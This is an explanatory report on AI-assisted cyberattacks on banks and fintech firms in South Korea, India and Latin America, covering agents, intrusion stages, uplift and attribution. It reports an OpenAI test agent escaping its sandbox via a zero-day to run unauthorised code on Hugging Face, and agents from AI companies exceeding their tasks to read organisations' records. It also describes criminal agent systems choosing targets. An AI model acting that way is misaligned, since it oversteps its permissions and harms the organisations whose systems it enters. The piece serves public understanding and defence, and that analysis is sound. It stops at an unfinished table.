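# AI models in cyberattacks on banks and critical infrastructure: evidence, attribution, capability uplift and defence

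## What does it mean to say that an AI model was used in a cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or to stop it from working, without the owner's permission. Criminals do it for money, intelligence services for information, and some hackers for the challenge. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and governments have reported attacks in which the intruder used a large language model, an AI system trained on text and code that can respond to requests in either. The victims include government agencies in Mexico and, in autumn 2026, several South Korean banks. Such attacks matter most for critical infrastructure, which consists of services such as water, energy, transport, health and payments whose failure would seriously harm a society.

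Reports of these attacks often use the phrase "the attacker used AI" for very different things. The attacker may have asked a chatbot to explain a technical term, or may have given a piece of software a target and left it to work unattended.

### Models, agents and the programs around them

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it by running large amounts of text and code through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, to improve the output. Further training prepares the model for particular tasks. The model cannot open a file or contact a server by itself. In a chatbot, its text appears on a screen, and a person has to act on it.

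An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can take a series of actions and react to their results. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, gives it a list of tools, such as a web browser or a memory for notes. When the model's output names a tool and an action, the scaffolding performs the action and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then names the next action, and this repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, this arrangement lets agents plan and pursue goals with much less human oversight than before.

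The loop lets an agent act on a network, whereas a chatbot can only advise. If a server refuses a connection, the agent receives the refusal as text and can try something else without a person's involvement. How far the agent gets depends partly on the model and partly on the tools, permissions and computing time people give it. *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), therefore advises financial firms to assess the risk of the whole AI system, not just the model.

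People use a model through a client program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the client and the model can come from different companies. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a second-hand account of findings by the security firm CrowdStrike, reports that some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions in the South Korean case appear to have run on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, both from other companies. Traces of Claude Code on an attacker's server therefore don't prove that the attacker used a Claude model.

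Where the model runs also matters. Most commercial models run on computers that the provider controls, so the provider holds account, payment and usage data about its customers (provider records) and can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer then gets no usage records, and the user can alter the model to weaken its safeguards. Attackers who use open-weight models give up some capability, though perhaps not for long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months, as Crisanto and colleagues report.

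### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder must take several steps before copying a bank's customer records. The table lists the usual stages in plain words, with the nearest terms from ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour, which many investigators use.

| Stage | What the intruder is after | An example at a bank | Nearest ATT&CK terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of what systems the target has and which are exposed | A list of the bank's public websites | Reconnaissance |
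| Entry | A first foothold | Access to a staff portal with a stolen password | Initial access, execution |
| Gaining privileges | The rights of a more powerful user | Control of an administrator's account | Privilege escalation, credential access |
| Moving between systems | A way from the first machine to the ones that matter | A path from a web server to a customer database | Discovery, lateral movement |
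| Theft, fraud or disruption | The purpose of the attack | Copied records, a false payment, or systems that no longer start | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

ATT&CK has fifteen such goals. Several of the others, such as hiding, disabling security tools and keeping access, run alongside the stages in the table. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect", which means whatever the attacker does inside to reach the goal. Real attacks seldom follow any of these lists in order. Intruders repeat stages when something blocks them and skip stages they don't need, for example when they find customer records on the first server.

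Attackers usually get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that can let someone do what they should not be able to do. The NCSC also counts useful features that attackers misuse and user errors, such as an easily guessed password, as vulnerabilities. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, usually because it does not know about it.

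Old flaws do a great deal of damage, although zero-days attract attention because no update can close them. Once a maker has issued a fix, every organisation that has not installed it remains open to an attack that others can now copy. According to Verizon Business figures cited by Crisanto and colleagues, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government critical list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. In the same data, attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by abusing passwords and other credentials in 13%.

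Organisations look for such weaknesses by hiring people to try to break into their systems. This authorised attack is called penetration testing, and the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares it to a health check at the doctor's. Testers use the tools and techniques that a real adversary might use, because a gentler test would miss weaknesses that an adversary would find. Criminals can use the same tools, because the software has no way to check whether its user has permission to attack a system. ARTEX, the main tool in the South Korean attacks, was a penetration-testing product.

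A request for an AI model to examine a server for flaws can read the same whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker, so a developer who blocks all such requests also blocks defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a dilemma for policymakers, who have no reliable way to tell helpful requests from harmful ones.

### What lies behind the door

"Hackers broke into a bank" can describe events of very different severity, depending on which systems they reached. Anyone on the internet can reach a bank's website, its mobile app, and perhaps a portal where loan brokers submit applications. Behind these are internal systems for staff, customer files and administration. A third group, the payment processes, includes the central ledger of who owns what and the connections through which banks settle with one another. An intruder in a broker portal may find names,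 incomes and phone numbers, but to move money they would have to get a false payment order past the bank's checks on payments. In an interview for *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University distinguished a bank's core networks from its less protected supporting ones, and likened entry through the latter to climbing in by a window.

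Disruption to the payment processes can also spread beyond one bank. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites the February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services. The outage was an operational failure, but it showed that such disruption can reach core financial markets.

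AI-written scam messages and deepfake calls to bank customers are a different kind of crime from an intrusion into a bank's systems. The criminal tricks a customer into sending money or giving up a password, and the bank's systems may work as intended throughout. But a deceptive email to a bank employee is part of an intrusion if its purpose is to gain access to those systems.

In a water or power company, the important boundary is between office IT and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. A thief who copies a water company's billing database harms customers but doesn't interrupt the supply. To do that, an intruder commonly has to cross from the office network into the control network and then send commands that have the intended physical effect. The UK AI Security Institute includes this crossing in one of its tests, a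 simulated power plant where the attacker starts in an ordinary IT environment and has to disturb the cooling system. A human expert would need around 15 hours to do this. MITRE keeps a separate version of its catalogue for industrial systems. According to a table by the security company Palo Alto Networks, it contains attacker goals with no office counterpart, including impairing the control of a process and inhibiting the functions that respond to faults.

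### Four degrees of AI involvement

A model can take part in any of these stages, to varying degrees. A practical way to rank the degrees is by how much the person still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines an agent's autonomy by how far its designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement. There are finer scales, such as the six levels in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), but four degrees are enough to understand most news reports. The thief in the examples below is invented.

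An AI model may only give advice. For example, a thief has found a savings bank's internal handbook but can't understand it. A chatbot explains what each department does and which one handles loans, and the thief does everything else.

An attacker can use a model to write code or messages. For example, a thief asks a model for a polite email in the style of the bank's helpdesk and a small program that sorts a stolen customer list by town. The model writes both, and the thief sends the email and runs the program.

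An AI model can carry out steps of an attack under a person's direction. For example, a thief already inside a bank's network connects an agent to it and asks where the loan files are. The agent searches, reports what it has found and stops. The thief reads the report and chooses the next step.

Saying that an AI model was used in a cyberattack can mean that it ran most of the operation. For example, a thief names a bank and the kind of records they want in the evening. By morning, the AI agent has worked through most of the stages and left the thief a summary and one decision to make.

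One attack can combine several levels of AI involvement, so a single label for the whole attack can be wrong about part of it. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AI systems did much of the technical work, but the intruder got into several of the agencies by manual methods. Crisanto and colleagues, who rely on an investigation by the firm Gambit Security, call the campaign a hybrid that a human directed.

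The speed of an attack is a poor guide to how much an AI model was involved. Scanning programs that use no language model have long tested large numbers of systems by repeating steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Mayoral-Vilches calls this automation and reserves the word autonomy for systems that adapt to situations their designers did not foresee. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its capability, meaning how well it performs. An agent may act without supervision and still perform poorly.

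Until the middle of 2026, there was little evidence for the highest degree of autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, identified at least one incident in which people stepped in only at critical decision points, but no attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. In July, an agent that OpenAI was testing used a zero-day vulnerability to escape its test environment, reached the internet and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It had been instructed to solve a set of security exercises and was looking for the answers. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, so the incident is weak evidence about what a criminal could do with a public product. But it shows that an agent can carry out several stages of a real intrusion without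 a person choosing each one.

### Use, difference and responsibility

A headline about an "AI hack" tends to merge the questions of whether the attacker used AI, whether the AI made a difference, and who was responsible. Evidence that answers one of these questions often does little to answer the others.

Session logs, files left on a server and provider records can all show that an attacker used an AI model. Without them, people have to infer it. Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Lee that AI had very probably played a part in the South Korean attacks, because humans could hardly have moved across a whole financial sector in a few days. His inference is reasonable, but conventional automation or a larger team could also explain some of the speed. The session records that CrowdStrike recovered from the attacker's servers are much better evidence.

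Showing that an AI model made a difference to an attack is harder than showing that it was used. Uplift is the usual term for the difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and what the same attacker would achieve without it. It is hard to establish because no one can observe the same attack both with and without the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but leaves open whether this has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall.

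Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike led the team that examined the South Korean attacks, and his company sells protection against such attacks. When asked what AI had enabled the unskilled attacker to do, he replied, "All of it," in an interview with Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. He also said that the attack succeeded because the systems had poor security. Both can be true, because the attacker may have needed the model to carry out the attack, and better security may still have stopped it. Individual cases may also not reveal AI's main effect, which Adrian and colleagues expect to be making familiar attacks faster and more widespread. That effect would show up in the number of victims across a sector, even if each case looked ordinary.

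Attribution is a judgment about who carried out or ordered an attack, stated with a degree of confidence. Knowing which tool was used does not identify the attacker. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identifies the software but not the attacker. ARTEX comes from China, but Lim warned against blaming China on that basis, because people anywhere can download and modify some Chinese models.

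Identifying who carried out an attack does not settle every question of responsibility. A bank may have left a system unprotected, and an AI company may have supplied the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acknowledged that its own test had caused the intrusion, so there was no unknown attacker to find. How far a company should answer for a break-in that none of its staff ordered is a question for law and policy.

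## What happened to South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026?

Between the end of September and 3 November 2026, 37 South Korean financial firms reported a total of 40 intrusions into their computer systems, in which about 473,000 records leaked. 도 (2026) reports these figures from the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the national financial regulator, in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*. Investigators found signs of AI agents in some of the attacks, but nobody has shown publicly that AI played a part in all 40.

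### The first week

Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest, was the first known victim. An outsider accessed the personal data of about 25,000 people there on 30 September, according to 이 (2026), in *AI로 무장한 해커 금융권 공격…‘자동화·동시다발’ 위협 현실로*. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, dates the first disclosures to the same day. The similarly prominent KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank soon reported leaks too, as did the regional BNK Busan Bank. By the evening of 3 October, the attacks had also reached Yegaram Savings Bank and the non-bank lender Hyundai Capital, according to 이 and 권 (2026), in *AI 해킹에 비상 걸린 韓금융…은행 이어 현대캐피탈·예가람저축은행도 뚫렸다*. Welcome Savings Bank brought the number of affected firms to seven.

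The big banks got most of the attention, although two of them had only small leaks. KB Kookmin reported a leak affecting 119 customers and Hana one affecting 89, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Yegaram's breach affected about 40,000 people, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), which cites *The Straits Times*. That is more than at the three big banks combined. Yegaram and Shinhan together account for about 65,000 of the roughly 68,000 people in the early counts.

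President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on Sunday 4 October. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that the FSC's chairman held an emergency meeting with the heads of the three big banks the same day. On 6 October the president said there were signs that AI agents had been used in at least some of the attacks, and that AI now let people without specialised skills hack easily. CrowdStrike had not by then published its findings from the attacker's servers. The public evidence was mainly traces of ARTEX, the penetration-testing product, on a server that investigators believed the attackers had used. This evidence supported the president's statement about at least some of the attacks, but no broader claim.

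### From seven firms to 37

The published totals grew quickly, and they do not all count the same thing. The earliest in the table comes from 예 (2026), in *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출 [금융권 전방위 해킹]*, which counted people and companies separately. The mid-October total comes from an FSC meeting covered by Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

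| Date of report | Firms | Data exposed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | 7 | About 66,000 people and 2,200 corporate records | 예 |
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people | Park |
| 6 October | 7 | At least 68,000 people | Smalley |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | Park |
| 5 November | 37 | About 473,000 records | 도 |

The first three totals may differ only in what they include. The people and corporate records in the first row add up to 68,200, so the later figure of 68,000 "people" may include companies. From mid-October the FSC counted records, and one customer can appear in several, so the rise to 473,000 does not mean that seven times as many people lost data.

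By 14 October the trouble had spread well beyond banks. That day's list included Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan, four savings banks (Yegaram, Welcome, DB and OK) and two credit finance companies (Hyundai Capital and KDB Capital). The others were two online investment firms (PFCT and Mouda), the electronic finance provider Brightfix, two cryptocurrency businesses (Streami and Pravang) and the Korean Federation of Community Credit Cooperatives.

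전 (2026) reported in *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다* that the total was 20 firms on 29 October, with insurers and investment firms among the latest. It nearly doubled in the following week, to 37 firms in the November count. These included ten electronic finance companies, five savings banks, five investment firms, four banks, three insurers and three cryptocurrency businesses.

Some of this growth probably came from regulators and firms searching harder for breaches. *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026) reported that in mid-October regulators were using the attackers' known IP addresses to search for further intrusions. Firms were also still checking their own systems. A company that reported a breach in November may therefore have lost the data weeks earlier, so the table cannot show whether attacks were becoming more frequent.

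Banks continued to report breaches in December. *은행권 해킹 도미노···국책은행 산은도 고객정보 유출 가능성* (노, 2026) reported on 4 December that the state-run Korea Development Bank had detected abnormal access to its pension and banking systems. Three days later, a leak of customers' personal credit information in 13 categories was confirmed, according to *산업은행 해킹 피해 공식 확인···개인신용정보 13개 항목 유출* (김, 2026). The same article counts at least eight banks with leaks since late September, up from four in the FSC's total of 3 November. The four additions are Korea Development Bank, Sh Suhyup, Jeonbuk and Jeju. The count includes any bank whose customer data hackers took, so it is not evidence that they used AI.

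### What the intruders reached and took

In the first wave, the attackers repeatedly probed systems on the edge of the banks' networks that employees, outside contractors and loan agents use, Park reported. They did not try to break directly into the core networks. According to Coker, they entered a service at one bank where brokers check the progress of loan applications, and a system at another that supports employees' work on mobile devices. Coker does not name the banks, but Shinhan's breach is known to have involved a service for loan brokers.

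Shinhan said the exposed data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, according to Lee. Data from the first seven firms also included resident registration numbers, the national identity numbers that South Koreans use with banks and public offices. 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 금융기관 해킹 정식 수사 전환…4개팀 28명 투입* (2026) reported that the leaked files also held names and contact details of loan brokers and outside software developers, and information about corporate clients.

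On 14 October the FSC said it had found no evidence that the attackers had taken account or card numbers, but on 5 November it listed account numbers among the most common items in the leaked data. It said it had not found any leak of account passwords. The October and November statements can both be correct, because the November total covered 21 more firms. In the reported statements, the FSC did not mention any confirmed theft of card numbers or any interruption to banking services.

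The November statement reported that intruders had stolen about 1 billion won (roughly $740,000) from some small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic finance companies and online lending platforms. Most of it came from accounts in which a company pools its customers' money, including cryptocurrency wallets connected to the internet, balances of spendable points, and deposits on lending platforms. The FSC said individual users had not yet suffered losses. The thefts were more serious than a leak of contact details because the intruders managed to transfer money. But the FSC's figures do not link the thefts to AI or to the attacker CrowdStrike studied.

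### One attacker or several?

News reports on the FSC's 14 October meeting differed in how firmly they linked the attacks to AI. Park's headline calls the attacks on the 16 firms "AI-driven", though the article itself says "suspected". 도 reports that officials were still investigating whether the incidents were connected, whether one attacker was behind them, and whether the hackers had used AI. 도's report is the better guide to what the regulator was prepared to confirm.

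CrowdStrike's findings suggest that a single operation was behind at least part of the wave. Coker reported that CrowdStrike researchers traced the attacks they examined to one IP address, which led them to the attacker's AI tools. They dated the campaign from late September to early October and said the total number of victims remained unconfirmed. Many of the breaches in the later totals became known well after that period. These could be late discoveries from the same campaign or the work of other people. ARTEX was open-source software, so a second group could have run it, and some of the intruders may not have needed AI.

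In the first week, the police were examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

### What the data makes possible

The main danger to customers is fraud by phone call (voice phishing) or text message (smishing). In early October, the FSC's chairman said there was no sign of a leak of data that criminals could use directly for unauthorised payments, but could not rule out phone or text scams.

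Knowing a person's income and loan limit makes scams easier. Hwang Sung-ho, who manages the Korean business of the security software company Nord Security, told Park that a phone number alone has limited value, but a criminal who can connect it to someone's income or potential loan limit can make a convincing, personal approach. Hwang's company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the reasoning is sound, because a caller who knows what a person earns and how much they can borrow sounds like somebody from the bank. The account numbers that leaked later can serve the same purpose, even though a thief cannot use one to empty an account without the password.

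Park reported that the attackers appear to have used personal information from earlier leaks to get into some of the Korean systems. The data they stole may have been meant for sale, since CrowdStrike found that the attacker had asked a model for help finding Korean groups on Telegram that trade in stolen data.

The FSC issued a consumer alert on 6 October, telling customers of the affected firms to watch for phishing and loan scams. A month later, authorities had received no reports of voice-phishing losses from the leaks, according to *금융권 해킹 2차 피해 아직 없어···특별대응기간, 연말까지 연장* (이, 2026). They still kept the alert in force and extended a special response period to the end of the year, while firms monitored for unusual transactions. A month is a short time to judge by, because people rarely change their income, phone number and identity number all at once, and the data could stay useful to criminals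 for years. Victims of scam calls may also struggle to show which leak supplied the caller's information.

The difficulty of tracing a loss to a particular leak affects compensation. The heads of the five largest commercial banks appeared before the National Assembly on 19 October, and those of KB Kookmin and Shinhan apologised. Hana's chief executive promised to compensate customers in full for any losses from the incident, though the bank had not confirmed any. The promise helps most those customers who can prove that their loss came from Hana's leak. The FSC is also reportedly pursuing a law that would make financial firms cover part of voice-phishing victims' losses even when the firms were not at fault. Such a rule could help victims who cannot trace a scam to a particular leak, but the FSC has left the limits and exemptions to later regulations.

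### The police inquiry

Police opened a preliminary inquiry in the first days of October and a formal investigation on 6 October. They suspected violations of the law on information and communications networks, and assigned a team of 28 from the national police's cyberterrorism unit. On 9 October they expanded the team to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026).

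The speed of the response was controversial. 서울신문's *6일 만에야… ‘AI 해킹’ 수사팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reported that the formal investigation had taken six days to start, and that some feared confusion over which agency was in charge could slow the early investigation. Police replied that they had begun a preliminary inquiry on 1 October, the day the media first reported the hacking, and had quickly secured log records. 이데일리's *경찰, '은행권 AI 해킹사건' 입건 전 조사 착수* (2026), citing the news agency Yonhap, had reported that the inquiry began on 2 October. The one-day discrepancy matters less than the early collection of the logs, which could have been lost if police had waited for a formal case.

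The confusion had a legal cause. On 2 October, in the middle of the first wave, South Korea launched a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which took over major crimes from the abolished prosecutors' office. Police have to notify the agency of certain hacking cases, including attacks on "national core infrastructure" and on electronic financial infrastructure. 뉴스토마토 reported that police judged the hacked firms not to be national core infrastructure and asked the FSC whether the affected systems were electronic financial infrastructure. So a breach at a large bank did not automatically count as an attack on infrastructure under the new law, and its classification depended partly on which system the intruder had entered.

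Police notified the agency, but on 23 October its Seoul office declined to open an investigation. According to 장 (2026), in *‘금융권 해킹’ 도로 경찰로… 수사권 혼선 현실화?*, the office explained that the police had started before the agency existed, had made considerable progress and were working with partners abroad. The decision kept the case with the police, who had collected the evidence, but it also added to worries that agencies would pass cases back and forth.

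Investigators need foreign help because the traces lead to many countries. Smalley reported that by 6 October, financial authorities had found 33 IP addresses that the attackers used, linked to at least 12 countries, including Japan, the United States, Thailand and Vietnam. Those addresses do not show where the attackers were, because traffic can be routed through machines almost anywhere. Police were also working with other countries to block the servers. No arrests were publicly known by early December.

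## What is known about AI-assisted attacks on financial firms elsewhere?

While South Korean regulators were still counting breaches in October 2026, reports of similar attacks came from India and Latin America. In India, criminals took money directly from lenders and payment companies, and a government agency that did its own forensic work found that AI agents had made the attacks much faster. In Latin America, a security start-up reported that a criminal group had used AI agents against more than 400 financial targets. Most of what is known about that case comes from the start-up.

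### Crafty Falcon

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber agency, uses the name Crafty Falcon for a campaign against Indian financial firms. It first warned about the campaign on 9 October and updated the warning in early November. The targets included non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). Banks also reported successful intrusions, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026).

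The attackers targeted the systems that pay out money. A digital lender may approve thousands of small loans, and its software sends the payment instructions automatically through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send commands to another. An intruder who can send instructions through the API in the lender's name can obtain a real payment without deceiving an employee. CERT-In's October warning concerned the misuse of these APIs. According to IANS, the attackers got in through weak points such as stolen credentials and test systems exposed to the internet, and made small transfers to check their access before attempting larger ones.

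According to a joint advisory from CERT-In and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, the criminals sent the money to "mule" accounts, which exist to receive and pass on stolen funds, and then quickly moved or withdrew it through two interbank payment systems. They also deleted transaction records, which made it harder to investigate the thefts and recover the money (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*).

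The Indian attackers reached the payment process. This went further than most of the attacks in South Korea, where intruders mainly copied customer data from systems at the edge of the banks' networks.

#### How much money was lost?

The advisories, as the press reported them, give no total for the campaign. I4C described "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions in individual cases, meaning tens of millions of rupees (a crore is ten million), but nobody can calculate a total without the number of cases.

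Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender, told the stock exchange on 2 November that 78 million rupees (somewhat under $1 million) had gone from one of its bank accounts to 82 others in a single day, according to Prokerala's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026). This was more than 40% of its consolidated net profit for the latest quarter. The company stopped the affected services, asked its bank to reverse the payments and freeze the receiving accounts, and prepared an insurance claim, so its final loss may be smaller.

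It isn't clear that Crafty Falcon was responsible. Many quick transfers to many accounts would fit the pattern that I4C described, but any thief who controls a company's payments needs accounts to receive the money. Prokerala's account of the filing doesn't connect the theft to AI. VCCircle's *Spandana Sphoorty Financial reports cyberattack involving its bank account* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also describes unauthorised debits that the company had identified.

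IANS's article on Crafty Falcon ends by naming Spandana, the State Bank of India and AU Small Finance Bank as lenders that had recently suffered attacks. The AU case looks quite different from the Crafty Falcon campaign, though the list could suggest that all three lenders were victims of it. IANS's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026) reports that a hacker group claimed to have taken customer information, and that the bank was investigating a possible leak from a software platform hosted by Salesforce. This is a suspected data theft, with no reported transfer of money.

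#### From days to hours

CERT-In's most important technical finding, reported in an advisory of 15 October, is that AI agents had cut the time between first entry and final impact from days to a few hours. The advisory refers to a "financially motivated campaign" against Indian organisations. It does not name Crafty Falcon, but the period, motive and type of tool match, so it very probably describes the same attacks.

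The same advisory reports that groups of agents worked in parallel for hours to days. This is compatible with the first figure, which covers only the few hours after entry, if the agents spent much of their time looking for a way in. The shorter interval is what matters to the victim, because a company that reviews unusual payments each morning could catch an intruder who needs three days to reach the payment system but would probably miss one who needs three hours. IANS reports that the attackers increasingly chose weekends and holidays, when fewer people are watching.

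CERT-In does not say how many cases its finding is based on, or describe the slower attacks it used for comparison. Some of the difference in speed could come from the choice of target, because a small lender with an exposed payment interface offers a shorter route to money than a large bank. Still, CERT-In did its own forensic analysis and has no security product to sell, which makes its finding more credible than a similar claim from a vendor.

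How much the agents did without people is less certain. IANS reports that the attackers used publicly available tools that can write custom attack scripts, adapt them to a system's responses and carry out large parts of an attack with minimal human intervention. This does not establish how often the attackers let the tools work that way.

#### The attackers came back

CERT-In reported in October that victims who had not fully fixed their systems were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. The November update described the same problem. According to IANS, intrusions continued at some organisations that had taken corrective measures after the earlier warnings, and in several cases the attackers returned to weaknesses that firms had not fully fixed.

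Criminals returned to easy victims long before AI, so repeat attacks do not prove that agents were involved. But agents make these attacks easier, because an attacker who already has a description of a firm's systems can set the software to work on them again with little effort. A partial repair may stop the software only until it tries the next weakness. CERT-In found that the underlying flaws were conventional, which suggests that more thorough repairs would have kept many of the attackers out.

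#### Agents that no criminal had sent

The advisory of 15 October also covers separate incidents in which nobody had set out to steal anything. AI companies told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing on the internet. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of the incidents only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found.

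CERT-In does not describe the organisations in these incidents as banks or lenders, so the incidents should not be counted as attacks on financial firms. They do suggest that the known cases are a skewed sample. A company eventually notices that money has left its account, but an agent that reads files may leave no trace that anyone checks. Indian officials may therefore know more about AI-assisted payment fraud than about AI-assisted data theft.

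### Altered records and approvals

A further advisory, published in CERT-In's *Advisories* on 20 November, deals with a different kind of payment fraud. The intruders changed the business records or approval arrangements that determine who gets paid, rather than sending false instructions directly to a payment interface. The organisation's ordinary process then made the payment.

If an intruder replaces a supplier's bank details in a platform's records with their own, the platform's next payment to that supplier goes to the intruder, even though the invoice is real and an authorised manager approves it. Checks on the payment request find nothing wrong because the false information is in the supplier's record.

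The victims included organisations outside finance, such as service providers that support government-linked payments and platforms that pay vendors or partners. CERT-In did not name an attacker or say how much money was missing, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

That headline attributes the payments to AI, but CERT-In does not. The agency puts the payment frauds in one category and attacks with AI agents in another, which it says came from "separate threat-hunting activities". Those agents searched for exposed systems, adapted known exploits and tried credentials at businesses, technology providers, government bodies and universities. AI may have helped with some of the payment frauds, but changing an account number in a database does not require it. These frauds should not be attributed to Crafty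 Falcon unless CERT-In or someone else establishes a link.

### CyberCartel in Latin America

On 21 October, the start-up Straiker published an investigation into a criminal group called CyberCartel. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, the first press report on the findings, reported that the group had used a network of AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 Latin American financial targets. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of Grok) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

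According to Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, known CyberCartel members have targeted the region's financial institutions for more than a decade. They first worked by hand and with ordinary scripts. More recently, they built an attack system they call CARLIY0S on top of PentAGI, a publicly available program that uses AI agents for penetration testing. They gave different jobs to different models and assigned four roles to Anthropic's Claude models. These were set up to weigh possible attacks and debate which targets to choose, and one acted as an arbiter and returned a final decision.

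If the system worked as configured, it let the models choose whom to attack next, a decision criminals normally make themselves. That would put at least part of the operation at the highest of the four degrees of AI involvement, in which a model runs most of an attack. But the configuration shows only what the group wanted the models to do. Only records of actual sessions could show how often the arbiter's decisions led to an attack and how often a person corrected them.

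#### What Straiker found

On 24 September, Straiker gained access to a snapshot of a database in which the group kept stolen information. It held 4,493 records, which five programs running on Grok had collected. The largest category was email addresses, with 2,911. The database also held passwords, 903 account numbers, 43 credentials for payment infrastructure, and more than 270 penetration-testing reports from May to September 2026. Straiker also lists zero-day exploits and backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a system. Besides the database, Straiker had the group's scripts and model configurations, and a shared store of knowledge that the agents used.

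This evidence is unusually direct because Straiker saw the attackers' side. Straiker says its investigation is, to its knowledge, the first "of its kind" to document such an operation from a criminal group's own working environment. CrowdStrike had a similar view of the South Korean attacks.

The evidence that the group used AI is much stronger than the evidence of how many firms it harmed. An email address does not give access to a bank's systems, and hundreds of account numbers could come from a single intrusion. Passwords may come from older leaks unrelated to the group's agents. If the group's own software wrote the 270 reports, they show that the group examined targets and believed it had found weaknesses, but not that it broke in each time. The payment credentials and backdoors are more worrying because they would be hard to explain without access to somebody's systems.

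#### Four hundred targets

A target becomes a victim only when an attack succeeds. If an attacker puts a bank on a list, scans its website and finds a flaw but fails to exploit it, the bank is still only a target. AI agents make this distinction more important because they let a small group examine hundreds of companies with little effort, so the number of targets can rise steeply while the number of breaches hardly changes.

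Press reports did not always distinguish targets from victims. The Information wrote of 400 targets. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, published two days after Straiker's research, stated in the rest of its headline that passwords and details had been stolen from more than 400 institutions. The article retold the same research, so it does not independently support the larger claim. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), which republishes a report by the news site Infobae, was more careful. It referred only to "targets" and presented the findings, including the group's supposed front company in Mexico, as Straiker's allegations.

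PYMNTS's *Hackers Employ Grok and Claude to Attack LatAm Banks* (2026) also hedged, writing that the group had "reportedly" used agents. All this coverage goes back to one company, Straiker, which sells products that test AI agents for weaknesses and protect them while they run. Its report concludes that security teams need to invest in AI-driven testing, detection and response. This commercial interest does not make Straiker's evidence false, but it does give the company a reason to prefer the most dramatic reading, and the report's headline refers to attacks on "400+" institutions.

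Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot could check Straiker's findings against their own records, at least where the group used the models through the companies' own services. Banks whose credentials appear in the database could say whether those credentials were current and whether anyone had used them. Even a few such confirmations would do more to establish whether the findings are accurate than further articles about the 400 targets.

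### How the three cases compare

| | South Korea | India (Crafty Falcon) | Latin America (CyberCartel) |
|---|---|---|---|
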